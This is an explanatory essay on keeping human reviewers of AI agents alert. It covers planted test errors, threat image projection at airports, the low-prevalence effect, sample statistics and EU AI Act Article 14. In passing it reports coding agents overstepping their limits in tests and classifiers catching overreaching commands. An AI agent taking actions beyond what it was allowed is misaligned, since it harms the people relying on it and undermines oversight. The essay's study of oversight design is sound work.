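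Returning some easy cases to reviewers may still be worth trying because it can be cheap. In the earlier example, a shop gave 900 easy refund requests to an agent, and a 6-point fall in the clerk's accuracy on the 100 hard ones cost $600 in extra mistakes. Suppose the shop gives 45 of the easy requests back to the clerk. The clerk's time costs $45, at $1 per request, and the clerk's slightly higher error rate on them adds about $9. The practice pays for itself if it preserves a little over half a percentage point of accuracy on the hard requests.

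Easy refunds may not exercise the judgement that hard ones need, so the shop could mix in some old disputes whose outcomes it knows, and hide the agent's answer until the clerk has decided. New clerks would need many more of these cases than experienced ones, because they would be learning the job, not just keeping in practice.

### Who reviews, and what the company rewards

A rested and skilled reviewer also needs a reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues propose assigning reviewers with the right expertise, making sure they do not benefit from approving, dropping volume targets, and rewarding good oversight. They base this on a 2024 analysis by Sterz and colleagues, not on a trial.

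The advice about targets is easy to accept, because a clerk who earns a bonus for closing 60 cases an hour loses money by opening photographs. Separating the roles is harder to judge. A programmer who wants a task finished has a motive to approve the agent's commands, but is also the person who knows which branches a colleague still needs. An outside reviewer would lack both the motive and the knowledge. Full-time reviewers would also not get the everyday practice that mixed roles gave Taobao's workers.

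### Signs of careless review

A company could check its existing records for signs that review is getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review times drop while the approval rate stays the same, or don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. Other possible signs are that reviewers disagree with the agent less often as they tire, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

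Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. Practice makes reviewers faster, a better agent gives them less to disagree with, and a better packet leaves them with fewer questions. Reviewers can also easily game these measures once they know about them. For example, a clerk can leave a case open for 30 seconds while reading something else. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure tends to stop being useful once people are judged by it.

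They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a company could reuse the data to judge employees' performance. A reviewer who fears this has a reason to hide tiredness instead of asking for a break. A company could reduce the risk by reporting only team averages to managers, but that would make it harder to find individuals who need help.

A sudden drop in review time is therefore better treated as a reason to test reviewers than as proof of carelessness. The company has to plant errors in the test so that it can be sure they are there.

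### Why people miss rare errors

Planted errors matter most when real ones are rare, because people are bad at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The later study also found that motivation reduces this effect, which gives some support to the advice on incentives.

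People who rarely see a target become less willing to report one, answer "absent" sooner and look at fewer objects, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They may also miss some targets because pressing the "absent" button has become a habit. A programmer who has approved 200 harmless commands in a row could start pressing "approve" out of habit too.

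Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session and missed a much smaller share of the cancers than radiologists had missed during ordinary screening.

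Kinds of target that rarely appear are also easier to miss. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A refund clerk might similarly catch many late claims but miss the month's only mismatched serial number.

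How far this applies to a reviewer depends on what triggers escalation. Errors are rare when the reviewer sees permission prompts or every large refund at a shop, but not when an agent escalates only its least confident cases.

Most attempts to make people miss fewer rare targets in visual searches have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe's group tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and these also increased false alarms. A compulsory delay may therefore not help reviewers notice rare errors.

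Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets through the task instead. They asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 ordinary displays, and telling people afterwards that each one had been there, helped them find more of the ordinary Ts without raising more false alarms. In a later version with 32 people and two possible targets, planted letters raised the share of ordinary targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

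But the benefit was narrow. When the target could be either a T or an O and the researchers planted only Ts, people found more Ts but no more Os. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets make similar targets seem more common, so people look harder for the features they share. If the same holds for refunds, planting late claims would not help clerks notice forged receipts.

### Fake guns in real bags

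Airports have used planted targets on a large scale. Orrd (2000), in *Is that a gun or just a security test?*, reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing software that inserted images of guns and explosives into X-rays of passengers' bags. The idea was about ten years old, but ordinary computers had only recently become fast enough for it.

In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it planted one. After a planted threat, the screener must inspect the real bag again without it. If there was no planted threat, staff search the bag. The system records every hit and miss, and the European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

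Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined almost 1.2 million such tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who were better at finding fake threats were also better at finding real ones. A typical screener caught 79% of the real items, while one who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake threats caught roughly 85%.

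This is good evidence that planted cases can measure a reviewer's ability, but it doesn't prove that they improve it. The average score rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or just familiar with the stored images. Screeners also caught a larger share of the fake threats than of the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean someone would stop 90% of real weapons.

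Part of the reason is that some of the threats the software inserts look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely situation. A gun might float at an angle above neatly packed clothes, or pass through the heel of a shoe. These problems affected 8% of the images with the threat in a bag and 65% of those with the threat among loose items in a tray.

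Results from medicine are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen. For a company that can afford a second reviewer, planted cases may be more useful for measurement than for catching more errors.

### What 12 out of 20 can show

Suppose a shop plants 20 wrong refund recommendations among a clerk's cases and the clerk catches 12. The measured catch rate is 60%, but with so few cases it depends heavily on luck. The 95% interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 39% to 78%, so the clerk might miss most errors or catch more than three-quarters of them.

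If a colleague catches 15 of 20 planted cases, the shop still can't tell which clerk is better, because two clerks with the same true catch rate of 67.5% would differ by three or more catches about 40% of the time. More tests narrow the range but take time to collect. The table assumes one planted case per working day.

| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% | 20 working days |
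| 50 | 30 | 46% to 72% | 50 working days |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% | 200 working days |

By the time the shop has 200 results, the clerk's skill may have changed, and the agent almost certainly will have.

Airports face the same problem even though they have far more data. Buser and colleagues calculated reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression, took an average of 125 planted threats per screener in each half-year. Decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8, which took 214, and ideally 0.9, which took 481. In the last half-year, when most screeners had high scores and differed little, 82% of all screeners had not seen enough planted threats to reach 0.8.

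The shop should therefore not rank its clerks on 20 cases each, but it can pool their results. If 30 clerks each judge 20 planted errors, the shop knows the team's catch rate to within about 4 percentage points. That is accurate enough to show a large drop after a new agent arrives, or to compare two versions of the review screen. The pooled results could also show whether clerks miss more errors in the last hour of a shift than in the first.

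### Planting errors in a review queue

To test a clerk, the shop could copy an old refund request, change the serial number in the photograph, and add a recommendation to approve it to the packet. If the clerk approves the request, the software blocks the payment and explains what the clerk missed. Because the request is a copy, no customer is waiting for an answer. To test reviewers of permission prompts, a company can change only the text of the command, as Anthropic did.

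The queue also needs planted requests that the clerk ought to approve. Otherwise a clerk who refused everything would get a perfect score. The airport data had this gap because the system did not distinguish false alarms from bags that staff opened for other reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid.

Realistic agent errors are harder to invent than realistic images of a gun. The shop can plant only mistakes it has thought of, and the most dangerous ones may be those that nobody expects. An invented customer may also have no order history, or write like the employee who made up the case. Clerks would learn to recognise these signs and score well without getting better at their job. The best test cases are probably real errors that reviewers missed and someone found later, with new ones added regularly. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing easy images once the average score approaches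 90%.

Planted cases can also create a false sense of safety. If nearly every threat a screener sees is fake, the screener may assume a bag is harmless once the system reports that it planted nothing. A programmer could likewise come to treat any alarming command as a test. Airports counter this with covert tests that use real objects. A software team could occasionally hide a fault in an agent's actual code changes on a test system and show the programmer no message when the test ends.

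Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is a minor measure, so a single miss may justify one, but retraining or a pay cut would need much stronger evidence. Clerks should also know that the tests exist, as the screeners did. Anthropic could keep its testers unaware of what it was measuring for one session, but employees will discover a permanent programme and may resent that it was kept secret.

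### Arguments against designing around human weakness

These proposals all take effort, and people may get better at reviewing without them. Web users didn't need compulsory breaks to learn when to trust a search engine. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers also seemed to improve with practice. Procedures designed for beginners could become a burden on reviewers as they gain skill.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Another difficulty is that people adapt by discovering their mistakes. Someone who opens a useless web page knows within seconds, but a clerk who approves a fraudulent refund may never find out. The objection is therefore strongest for work in which errors are discovered quickly. For other work,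 planted cases could provide some of the missing feedback.

Another view is that reviewers mostly need better information. The crew of flight 447 got no message that their speed readings disagreed, and the coding agents in Yang and colleagues' tests stopped overstepping once the request stated its limits. If faults like these explain most bad decisions, a company should fix its screens and instructions before it reorganises people's working days.

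Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their proposals are tools. But they point out that explanations can be wrong and can persuade people to accept a wrong answer, as the green ticks in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' display may have done. A better screen also can't give a new clerk the experience to recognise a forged receipt. Improving the packet first still seems sensible because it is quick and cheap, provided the company then plants errors to check that reviewers catch more than before.

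The most serious objection to these proposals is that human review may become unnecessary. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and adding the people's refusals to the classifier's barely raised the total caught. Machine checkers do not get bored, and they can improve with every new model. If agents also become better aligned, meaning that they more reliably do what people intend, they will propose fewer dangerous actions. On this view, a company would do more good by spending money on better checkers than on breaks and practice for reviewers.

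Mitchell and colleagues respond mainly to the point about alignment. They say that nobody has demonstrated agents that need no oversight, that current rules still require oversight, and that training on people's preferences could reproduce the weaknesses of tired reviewers. This does not fully answer the challenge, because a machine checker only has to be better than a person to replace one, and for obviously dangerous commands it already seems to be.

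The argument for replacing human reviewers with an automated checker is weaker when the checker lacks a fact that a person could supply, such as who owns the files, or when the decision depends on what somebody wants. People also have to find out how good the checker is. Anthropic could estimate how often its classifier missed overreaching actions only because it had real examples to test the classifier on. A company that relies on automated checkers might need far fewer reviewers, but they would have to be skilled enough to recognise errors the checkers missed.

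### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law already requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, but probably not a shop's refund agent.

Article 14 requires that the people assigned to oversee such a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be in a position to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the fact-checkers who were warned that the AI's verdict could be wrong still did worse when it was wrong. Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

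Its strictest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in policing and border control cases where this requirement is legally considered disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, as in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.
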